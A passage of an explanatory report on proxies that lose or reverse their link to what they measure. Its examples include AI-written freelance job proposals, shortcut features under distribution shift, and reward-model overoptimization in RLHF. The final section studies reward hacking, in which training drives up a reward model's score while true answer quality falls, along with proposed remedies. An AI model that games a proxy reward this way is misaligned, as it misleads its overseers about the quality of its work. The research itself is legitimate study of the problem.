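Two studies of Freelancer.com, an online job market, found a similar collapse, but mostly without a change of sign. Employers on the site post small jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that writes a proposal tailored to the job. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each addressed the particular job, and marked down any that were nearly identical to another by the same worker. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on a job and the application, which averaged about 90 seconds before ChatGPT. Tailored proposals were evidently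 still worth reading despite taking so little time, because most applicants didn't write them.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between each proposal and its job description, on a scale from 0 to 1. A callback means the employer started a private conversation with the applicant.

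| Link | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Galdin and Silbert: price cut as attractive to employers as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Galdin and Silbert: change in five-star completion per extra point of tailoring | +1.7 points | 0.0 points |
| Cui and colleagues: change in callbacks, from no overlap to full overlap | +3.7 points | +1.8 points |
| Cui and colleagues: change in job offers, from no overlap to full overlap | +0.34 points | 0.00 points |

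(Points in the last three rows are percentage points. "Before" means before ChatGPT's release for Galdin and Silbert, and before the site's own tool for Cui and colleagues. "After" means from late March 2024 for Galdin and Silbert, and the first five months of the tool for Cui and colleagues.)

Only the second row compares the signal with how well the hired worker did the job, which is close to the signal's target. That link fell to zero, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, so a strong reversal is as unlikely as the old relationship surviving. But the figure covers only people who were hired. An employer who hires someone despite a generic proposal has probably seen something else to like, which pulls the measured link downwards, as with the firm that hired on either a test or a task. Galdin and Silbert make this point about the earlier figure, and it applies to the later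 one too.

The other rows describe employers' choices. The callback correlation in the third row fell by 52 per cent but stayed positive. Together, the first two rows suggest that in 2024 employers were still paying extra for tailored proposals that no longer predicted better work. But they had started to adjust. In the study by Cui and colleagues, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51 per cent among employers who had hired on the site before and by 28.5 per cent among those who hadn't. Employers also gave more weight to workers' reputations when choosing whom to contact.

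Honest writers suffered too. Cui and colleagues found that the increase in callbacks associated with better tailoring shrank by 70 per cent for proposals written with the site's tool, and by 36 per cent for those written without it. Some applicants in the second group may have used ChatGPT, but employers were probably discounting everybody's tailoring because they couldn't tell whose was genuine.

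The tool's effect on proposals resembles the mild gaming in the table of four people. Access to it increased tailoring most among workers who had previously written the most generic proposals, so the gap between them and the better writers narrowed.

These data show one clear change of sign. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher tailoring scores. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer got lower scores, even when Galdin and Silbert compared proposals by the same worker. The tool's own text averaged about 12, compared with 5 for proposals from before ChatGPT, so people who took the time to change it may have tended to lower the score. This fits the suggestion that very complex prose is a sign of an assisted paper that nobody revised.

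Effort is itself only a proxy for good work, but it predicted five-star completion almost as well after the change as before. Among applications written with the tool, Cui and colleagues found that about three more minutes of editing went with a chance of an offer 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44 per cent. They caution that the editing may not have caused the difference, because applications that workers edit for longer may also appeal to employers for other reasons. Together these findings make it plausible that a very high tailoring score is a bad sign among AI-written proposals. However, neither study tests this against the quality of the finished work, and the chance of an offer fell only slightly as tailoring scores rose in this group.

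Galdin and Silbert's most quoted results come from a simulation. They fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then removed all written proposals from it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, partly because more able workers tended to have higher costs and so lost out when applicants could compete only on price. Wages fell by 5 per cent, and the total benefit to workers and employers fell by 1 per cent.

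Nobody observed these shifts on the real site. In the months after the tool appeared, Cui and colleagues found no visible change there in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed. This is compatible with the simulation, since who gets hired can change while the totals stay the same, and real employers could still read proposals and give more weight to reputation. The simulation also shows the harm from losing a signal entirely, which is different from trusting one that has reversed.

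### The padlock and the badge

For years, web browsers showed a padlock when the connection to a site was encrypted, and many people wrongly took it to mean that the site was honest. Encryption once took website owners some money and effort to set up, but now they can get it free in minutes, so most phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, have it too. Many people therefore think the padlock has become a warning sign.

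That doesn't follow. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sites are phishing sites and 80 of those 100 have a padlock. The table shows the risk under two assumptions about the legitimate sites.

| | 95% of honest sites have a padlock | 60% of honest sites have a padlock |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites among those with a padlock | 80 of 9,485 (0.8%) | 80 of 6,020 (1.3%) |
| Phishing sites among those without | 20 of 515 (3.9%) | 20 of 3,980 (0.5%) |

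A padlock is a bad sign only if phishing sites are more likely to have one than honest sites are, so the 80 per cent figure for phishing sites can't show whether the sign has reversed without the figure for honest sites. Nearly all well-run sites now use encryption, so the real case is probably closer to the left-hand column. The padlock is now such a weak sign of honesty that it is hardly worth noticing, but its absence may still be a reason for caution.

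The blue badge on X, formerly Twitter, is a more promising candidate for a reversal. Until November 2022, the company gave it free to prominent accounts whose identity it had checked. It then began selling the badge to subscribers, and impersonators soon bought it. Honest users and fraudsters pay the same fee, so the badge is no longer easier for honest users to get, and fraudsters may gain more from looking official. Fraudsters could therefore become more likely than honest users to buy it.

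The usual evidence, though, is a count of how many false posts come from accounts with a badge. X shows subscribers' posts more prominently, so badge holders should be over-represented among widely shared posts of every kind, including true ones. Suppose that only a small minority of accounts have badges, but 75 of 100 widely shared false posts about some event come from them. That count wouldn't by itself show that a badge holder's post is more likely to be false.

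The false posts should be compared with true posts that spread as widely. Suppose there are 300 of these true posts. If badge holders posted 240 of them, then 24 per cent of the badge holders' posts in this sample are false, compared with 29 per cent of the others, so the badge is still a weak sign that a post is true. If badge holders posted only 150, the figures are 33 and 14 per cent, and the badge is now a sign that a post is false.

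Whether the badge reversed may also depend on what it is taken as a sign of. It could have come to suggest that an account did not belong to the person it named, while only becoming a weaker sign that the account's posts were true. Until April 2023, many of the old badges also remained alongside the paid ones, with the same blue tick. During those months the badge could have been a bad sign among accounts that had bought it but still a good sign among all accounts. Complex prose could likewise remain a good sign across a pool of papers if only a few had AI help.

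## When does accuracy in testing predict failure under new conditions?

A machine-learning model can rely on a misleading sign even when nobody is faking it. A shortcut feature is an input that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. If the doctors' explanation is right, asthma was a shortcut feature in the pneumonia records, because it predicted survival only while asthmatic patients got intensive care.

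*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows are photographed in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network learns to recognize the landscape instead of the animal, and it fails on photos of cows on a beach. As with the pneumonia records, testing on more photos from the same source wouldn't expose the mistake.

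A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it is later used on. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two kinds. In a diversity shift, the new inputs are of a kind absent from the training data, such as photos taken at night. In a correlation shift, the link between a shortcut and the answer changes or reverses.

### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset in which a shortcut, colour, reverses between training and testing. They started with MNIST, a standard set of grey handwritten digits. The task is to say whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but they flipped a random quarter of the labels, so even reading every digit correctly gives only 75 per cent accuracy. They then coloured each image red or green according to its label, but used the wrong colour for 20 per cent of the images in one training group, 10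 per cent in a second, and 90 per cent in the test group.

The correlation between digit and label is therefore about +0.5 in all three groups. The correlation between colour and label is about +0.6 and +0.8 in the training groups and −0.8 in the test group. Colour is right 85 per cent of the time across the two training groups. When colour and digit disagree there, colour is more likely to be right, so the most accurate rule for the training data ignores the digit.

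| Method | Accuracy, training groups | Accuracy, test group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible colour-blind classifier | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The network from ordinary training does so badly in the test group that anyone who reversed all its answers would be right 83 per cent of the time. (Its 87.4 per cent on the training groups is more than colour alone can provide, so it must also have memorized some of the images.)

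Invariant risk minimization looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training group. A classifier that goes by colour should be 80 per cent confident in one group and 90 per cent confident in the other. One that goes by the digit should be 75 per cent confident in both. The practical version of the method adds a penalty to the usual training error:

total = sum over groups of [error + λ × (slope of the error as the model's outputs are scaled up or down)²].

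Here λ is the weight of the penalty. If the model is too confident for one group and not confident enough for another, rescaling its outputs would reduce the error in each group. The slopes are therefore not zero, and the penalty is large, which discourages the model from relying on colour.

The method loses 16.6 points of accuracy on the training groups and gains 49.8 on the test group. But it depends on the colour being wrong more often in one training group than in the other. If the colour had been wrong for 15 per cent of the images in both, the colour would have looked just as stable as the digit, and more useful.

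### How the same shift can favour or punish the better model

We can also treat each model as one case. The proxy is then the model's accuracy on fresh data from the same source as its training data (in-distribution accuracy), and the target is its accuracy under new conditions (out-of-distribution accuracy).

The six invented models in the table each judge a random share of Coloured MNIST images by colour and the rest by the digit. They may mistake a high digit for a low one or vice versa.

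| Model | Images judged by colour | Digits read correctly | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 61% | 46% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 69% | 54% |
| C | 20% | 100% | 77% | 62% |
| D | 0% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| E | 50% | 100% | 80% | 42.5% |
| F | 100% | (not used) | 85% | 10% |

Among models A, B and C, which differ only in skill, accuracy out of distribution rises by one point for each point gained in distribution. Among models D, C, E and F, which differ only in how much they use colour, it falls by 6.5 points. The sign of the relation therefore depends on which models one compares. A researcher who had only A, B and C would see a steadily rising line, even though all three use a shortcut that has reversed.

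### The rising line

Researchers found the rising pattern first, mostly in image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy out of distribution against its accuracy in distribution. They converted each accuracy to standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes about 2. On this scale, the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

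| Training data | New conditions | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object) | A newly collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet (a large photo collection) | A newly collected test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks already trained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 0.881 | 66 |
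| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 | 63 |

Models usually lost accuracy under the new conditions, but their ranking stayed the same. Changing a network's size, the amount of training data or the length of training mostly moved it along the line relating accuracy in testing to accuracy under the new conditions.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, models trained to detect tumours in tissue slides are tested on slides from another hospital. Models with 95 per cent accuracy in distribution scored from about 50 to 95 per cent on the new slides. For CIFAR-10 photos with random noise added, R² was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photos. A different split of the wildlife data also gave a less regular relation. In these cases the linear relation was weak or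 absent rather than negative.

A simple theory explains when to expect a line if accuracy under new conditions is plotted against test accuracy. It treats each class as a cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions, and the shift in conditions moves the clouds partly in a random direction. That direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction a given classifier relies on, so the random movement has little effect on any of the classifiers. The prediction of a line fails if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction.

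### Fitting the noise

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe circumstances in which models that are more accurate in testing can be less accurate under new conditions. In their main experiment, they trained about 400 networks to recognize five kinds of site in satellite images. They chose the training images so that 90 per cent followed a fixed pairing of site with region of the world, which gave the networks a shortcut. For some of the networks, they also corrupted the labels with a probability of one half.

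With clean labels, networks that were more accurate in distribution were also more accurate on later images. With noisy labels, the relation was negative among networks that had fitted their training data perfectly, including the wrong labels. Among the rest, it was positive but weaker than with clean labels. When the pairing of site with region was removed but the noise was kept, the relation was close to zero. In this experiment, neither the pairing nor the noise produced a negative relation by itself.

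In Coloured MNIST, the relation between accuracy in testing and accuracy under new conditions similarly changed from positive at low levels of label noise to negative at higher ones. The networks had different widths, and all reached zero training error.

A network can't fit a wrong label using the features that matter for the task, because those indicate the right label. It has to use nuisance features, which are features of the image that have nothing to do with the task. Stopping training before the network has fitted everything leaves it with less need for them. Some narrower networks and some with stronger penalties on large weights also hadn't fitted the noise, so the benefit seems to come from not memorizing wrong labels, however one achieves that.

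Sanyal and colleagues prove a theorem for classifiers that add up weighted features and decide by the sign of the total. It gives a minimum for the error after a shift, under three conditions:

- The classifier gives more than negligible weight to its nuisance features.
- The new conditions move those features, on average, in the direction that counts against the classifier's answer.
- The original totals were small enough for the combined movement to change their sign.

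Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.05 to each of 100 nuisance features, which normally vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. On familiar data, their effects mostly cancel, typically changing the total by 0.05 × 0.3 × √100 = 0.15. If new conditions move every feature by 0.25 in the harmful direction, the effects add up to 0.05 × 0.25 × 100 = 1.25. Relying on nuisance features can therefore reduce accuracy only slightly in distribution but greatly out of distribution. In simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy in distribution but lowered it out of distribution, because they contained more wrong labels to fit.

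The second condition is the hard one to meet. In these simulations, Sanyal and colleagues calculated the shift from each trained classifier's own weights, so it targeted that classifier. Miller and colleagues expected the line to break under this kind of shift. Real changes of hospital or season don't depend on the model's weights, and I expect that under them about as many randomly acquired nuisance weights would help accuracy as hurt it. The satellite experiment is better evidence because its test images came from an existing benchmark, but the heavy label noise and the shortcut were still artificial.

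### Falling lines in existing datasets

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the tissue slides again in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They started with ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random starting points, and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on the new hospital's slides, although the in-distribution differences were small. A method that makes classifiers rely on different features produced a wider range of accuracy. In some plots, out-of-distribution accuracy first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

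They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of the models those studies compared. When they kept only the versions with ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the falling lines disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar in-distribution accuracy but very different results on the new slides.

They then tested five more datasets and found some inverse pattern in four. It was clear in a task of sorting paper abstracts by subject, where the new conditions were abstracts from a different period, and in Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that reverses the link between birds and backgrounds. For online comments, it was much stronger when they retrained the whole network than when they retrained only the last layer. For yearbook portraits, it was a small trade-off among the best models. In the fifth dataset, on hospital readmissions, the relation was mostly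 positive.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on shortcuts. They show that when those conditions hold, there should not be a strong positive relation, or rising line, between accuracy in testing and accuracy under the shift. They find this relation in most leading benchmarks and conclude that those benchmarks don't test what people use them to test. They recommend looking for natural disruptions, such as a pandemic, that change the shortcuts. Models A, B and C suggest a small qualification, because a rising line can also appear under a suitable shift if the models differ only in skill, but the line is still poor evidence that shortcuts are harmless.

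A positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy over a whole test set can also hide a negative one within a subset. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched test sets for subsets on which models with better in-distribution accuracy do worse. For chest X-rays from a hospital system not in the training data, the correlation across models was +0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000.

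This is arithmetically possible because the gains can be concentrated in a minority of the images. If a better model's accuracy is 2 percentage points lower on 77 per cent of the images and 10 points higher on the rest, its overall accuracy is still about 0.8 points higher.

A search for negative correlations will tend to find some by chance, so the researchers checked the subsets on models not used in the search. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets and was weak for the images that models most often got wrong. The largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 made up roughly half of a set of online comments, but only 6 per cent of a set of sketches.

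How much this matters in practice depends on whether the cases a model is used on resemble the subset. In the X-ray data, better models did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs). But the label for one of these conditions applied to 68 per cent of the subset and 61 per cent of all the images, so it would hardly help a hospital identify the patients at risk.

### Language models

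Among the language examples, the online comments come closest to a reversal, but none of the models tested on them was newer than GPT-2, from 2019. Work on newer language models mostly shows that accuracy drops under new conditions, without showing that it drops most for the better models.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that detect malicious prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, classifiers scored 8.4 points higher on familiar datasets than on datasets left out of training. Signals that identify a dataset overlap with signals of malice, so a classifier can do well partly by recognizing where a prompt came from.

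*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) looks in the activations of four language models for directions that distinguish correct from incorrect code. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, mean accuracy was 52 per cent when the direction came from the same benchmark's data. It fell to 35 per cent with data from another benchmark and 22 per cent with synthetic data. The loss was much smaller on HumanEval, an older set of problems, where the corresponding figures were 50, 43 and 42 per cent.

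Both papers test classifiers built on a few language models. They do not establish whether a language model with a higher test score is likely to do worse under new conditions. That question also matters for reward models and safety tests.

### Do invariance methods help?

*When Benchmarks Lie* tests seven standard remedies, including methods that try to remove whatever identifies the dataset. They changed accuracy on unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Deleting the directions that identify a dataset gave the worst result, which makes sense if those directions also carry information about malice.

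*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for coping with new conditions on seven image datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the special methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) revisits that comparison and attributes most of the gains reported earlier to inconsistent evaluation.

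Some of the failures come from the methods themselves. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) finds that the practical version of invariant risk minimization fails on variants of Coloured MNIST, most visibly when colour is the stable feature and the digit is the shortcut. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) reports that most such methods fail on Coloured MNIST because the features they find are invariant only across the training groups.

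Methods designed to avoid shortcuts are unlikely to beat ordinary training on a benchmark where no shortcut reverses, because avoiding a shortcut lowers accuracy while the shortcut still works, as Coloured MNIST shows. But even where colour does mislead, the gain from these methods may be small. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses a version of Coloured MNIST on which ordinary training does much better than on the original. With 500 training images, invariant risk minimization reached 72 per cent accuracy under the new conditions and ordinary training reached 69 per cent. With 2,000 images, the figures were 91 and 90 per cent.

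Information about the new conditions seems to help more. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) presents a method that also uses a small amount of unlabelled data from those conditions. It improved on ordinary training by 38.9 per cent on Waterbirds and 6.6 per cent on Coloured MNIST, while some older methods did worse than ordinary training. I would use an invariance method when a known shortcut varies in strength between the training groups, and otherwise start with ordinary training.

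### Choosing a model by its validation score

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best validation score, which is its accuracy on familiar data held back from training. The risk depends on how often higher validation accuracy goes with lower accuracy under new conditions, and nobody has a good estimate of that. The relation is usually positive when researchers compare very different models on a whole test set. Negative relations turn up more often among versions of the same model, on selected parts of a test set, and where a shortcut reverses. Teney and colleagues found negative relations in four of five datasets, but they say the overall frequency is difficult to estimate. Their count can't settle it because the datasets came from research on this very problem.

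A developer choosing between very different models can therefore expect the validation score to be a reasonable guide, as long as the new conditions are not too far from the original ones. The score is a weaker guide to when to stop training or which version of one model to keep, the decisions developers use it for most. In the Coloured MNIST results, a developer who relied on it would choose the network with 17.1 per cent accuracy in the test group over the one with 66.9 per cent.

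The same problem affects the tuning of invariance methods. On Coloured MNIST, choosing the penalty weight λ based on familiar data would favour a value near zero, which is equivalent to ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing between its versions. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy on several distributions, because researchers who discard every model with a lower validation score can't discover that one of them was better on another distribution.

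More data from the same source is unlikely to help. If most cows in a collection stand on grass, a collection ten times as large will have the same bias.

When there are no labels for the new conditions, measuring how often models agree with one another may also help predict their accuracy. According to Sanyal and colleagues, Baek and others found that agreement between neural networks in distribution correlates with their agreement out of distribution. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so if agreement and accuracy follow the same line, one can use agreement to estimate accuracy under the new conditions. This method fails when the models share a shortcut. Two classifiers that judge Coloured MNIST images only by colour agree on every image in every group, even though their accuracy falls from 85 per cent to 10 per cent.

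## When does a reward model's score turn against quality?

A validation score only helps a developer choose among models that already exist, but a reward model's score also shapes the model being trained.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers written by people. They then fit a reward model r to people's choices between pairs of answers, on the assumption that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

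1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points means 95 per cent. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change these chances.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers and the reward model scores them. People no longer judge the answers. In one common version, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the average score for that prompt. The training algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This process repeats over many steps.

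Developers usually subtract the KL penalty, described earlier, from the reward. To calculate the new model's divergence from the starting model, we find how many times more likely each of the new model's answers has become, then average the logarithms of these ratios. If every answer it gives had become ten times as likely, the divergence would be about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

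Best-of-n sampling optimizes against the same score without any training. OpenAI gives its divergence from ordinary sampling as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 10 for n = 60,000. Because the divergence grows slowly with n, best-of-n applies only light optimization pressure. In OpenAI's work on summarization and similar tasks with models of the GPT-3 era, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

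### A model in place of people

Measuring precisely how quality falls would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and measured quality by the gold model's score.

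The gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Two simple curves fitted the gold score well as functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence. Their constants, a and b, depend on the reward model.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality | d(a − bd) | d(a − b log d) |
| Slope | a − 2bd | a − b log d − b |
| Peak, where the slope is zero | d = a/(2b) | d = exp(a/b − 1) |
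| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b exp(a/b − 1) |
| Back at the starting quality | d = a/b | d = exp(a/b) |
| KL divergence there, relative to the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

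Past the peak, the effect reverses and more optimization lowers quality, but the optimized model can remain better than the starting model well beyond that point. If best-of-n peaks at 3 nats, which takes about 54 answers, quality returns to its starting level at 12 nats, which takes about 440,000. By this curve, best-of-n would probably become too expensive for a developer before it did worse than no selection at all. Reinforcement learning can take optimization much further.

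Larger reward models had a smaller b, which in reinforcement learning moves the peak to a much higher divergence. For example, if a is 1 and b falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the divergence at the peak rises from 7.4 to 20 nats. A larger language model gained less from training than a smaller one but peaked at almost the same divergence.

The curves are averages over many questions, and the curve for a single question can look very different. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

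| Answers sampled | Winning answer | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4 to judge quality, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. So the reversal doesn't depend on having a separate reward model. Long answers are a known, easy way to win approval, but penalizing them did not prevent the reversal.

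### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall in quality on extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Independent bell-curve noise in the reward model can't explain the fall, since it only weakens a proxy without reversing it.

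*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses, in one of its proofs, an ideal reward model that scores each answer at exactly its expected quality given the preference data. The average score of any model's answers then equals their expected quality, so raising the score can't lower quality. For quality to fall as the score rises, a real reward model has to overrate the kinds of answer that training makes common.

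Even the ideal reward model runs out of information. Aouad and colleagues show that when quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most roughly

σ √(2 × min(K, log(pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 per cent, 30,000 comparisons support about 5.7 nats of optimization and 300,000 support about 8. Going further brings no more benefit, but with the ideal reward model it also does no harm, so this is a limit and not a reversal.

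Tests of the formula used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best quality each reward model could deliver grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so collecting more preferences helps, but with steeply diminishing returns.

Quality can also fall because the model reaches a limit on what it can do at once. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, treat each way the model could behave as a point in a solid with flat faces. The point's coordinates are how often the model takes each action in each situation, and a reward is a direction. Inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also improves the target if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. At a face, the model can only keep raising the proxy by moving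 along the face, which may make the target worse.

Suppose an agent produces x units of one good and y of another, with 2x + y at most 10. The target is x + y and the proxy is x. (The numbers are invented.)

| Stage | x | y | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Reaches the limit | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The effect begins to reverse at the limit, where each extra unit of x reduces y by two units. The same trade-off destroyed beauty in the world that maximized happiness.

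If we know that the target's direction is within θ degrees of the proxy's, the target must improve while the agent moves within 90 − θ degrees of the proxy's direction, so we can stop the agent when it leaves that range. Here θ is 45 and the slide along the limit is at 63 degrees to the proxy, so the agent stops at x = 3, the best point. But the rule uses only the size of the angle, so it can also stop the agent too early. If the target had been x − y, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, the slide would have raised it from −1 to 5, and stopping would have missed that gain. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, stopping early prevented the decline in every case but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average.

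### What the KL penalty misses

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. Quality depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. At a given distance, the penalty raised the reward model's score but did not measurably improve quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

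A distance penalty also rests on the assumption that a model close to the original can't exploit the reward much. Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that this assumption fails when the reward's error has a heavy tail. Suppose that under the original model, an error of at least x has probability x^−3 and is unrelated to quality. A new model gives answers with an error of at least 10,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least 100, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.22 nats. If it instead gives answers with an error of at least a million one time in a thousand, the average reward rises by at least 1,000 and the divergence falls to about 0.03 nats.

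The penalty therefore hardly discourages this behaviour, and answers are no better on average than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The reward becomes useless as a guide to quality, but a high reward does not become a sign of low quality. With an exponential tail, making errors of 10,000 that common would require a KL divergence of about 100 nats, so the penalty would discourage them. The tails looked light in the real reward models they measured, so the theorem is more a warning about rewards that developers might use in future than an explanation of the curves above.

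In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) propose a definition of reward hacking with two conditions. First, the proxy must correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that a reference policy, usually the model before training, produces. Second, optimizing the proxy must lead to a lower true reward than the reference policy gets. In this report's terms, a proxy that works on its reference distribution undergoes a reversal of effect, measured from the starting point. A model whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still higher than at the start doesn't count as reward hacking.

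The definition leads to a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation under the reference policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. We can split the proxy into ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an unrelated part. Training may raise the proxy entirely through the unrelated part, but the average of that part can't move by more than √χ². Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which averages (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the reference policy's behaviour. So

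true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)) / ρ.

If ρ is 0.5, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.27 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 instead, the formula no longer rules out a fall in true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, the model with a KL divergence of 0.22 has a χ² divergence of about 100 million, because χ² squares the ratio of probabilities and so heavily penalizes making a very rare answer common. They also compare how often the two policies reach each situation, not only what the policies do there, since small changes at each step can lead an agent into quite different situations. In four settings, including training from human feedback, their penalty prevented reward hacking better than the KL penalty did.

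### Advantages with the wrong sign

If the reward model rates a bad answer above its group's average, training makes that answer more likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how easily each such judgement could flip. A typical reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, and its last layer adds them up with fixed weights. Changing those weights by at most ε can change an answer's advantage by at most ε times the distance between its list and the group's average list. The sign is therefore certain to survive any change smaller than

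Δ = |advantage| / distance.

Their method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ before training on it. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.6, at distances of 2 and 6 from the average, and ε is 0.15. The first has a Δ of 0.3 and keeps half its advantage. The second has a Δ of 0.1, so its multiplier is −0.5, and training makes that answer slightly less likely instead of more likely.

The table gives the share of answers that a separate judge model preferred to a reference answer written by a person.

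| Task and model | Before training | Ordinary training | With sign weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |
| Summarizing, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summarizing, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |

In the first two rows, ordinary training made the models worse than they were before it, so its effect reversed even when measured from the start. In the last two rows, it helped. The new method was usually the best of those tested, but the researchers chose the settings for every method that scored best with the judge, which a developer without such a judge couldn't do. Sign weighting also didn't prevent a collapse when the KL penalty was very weak.

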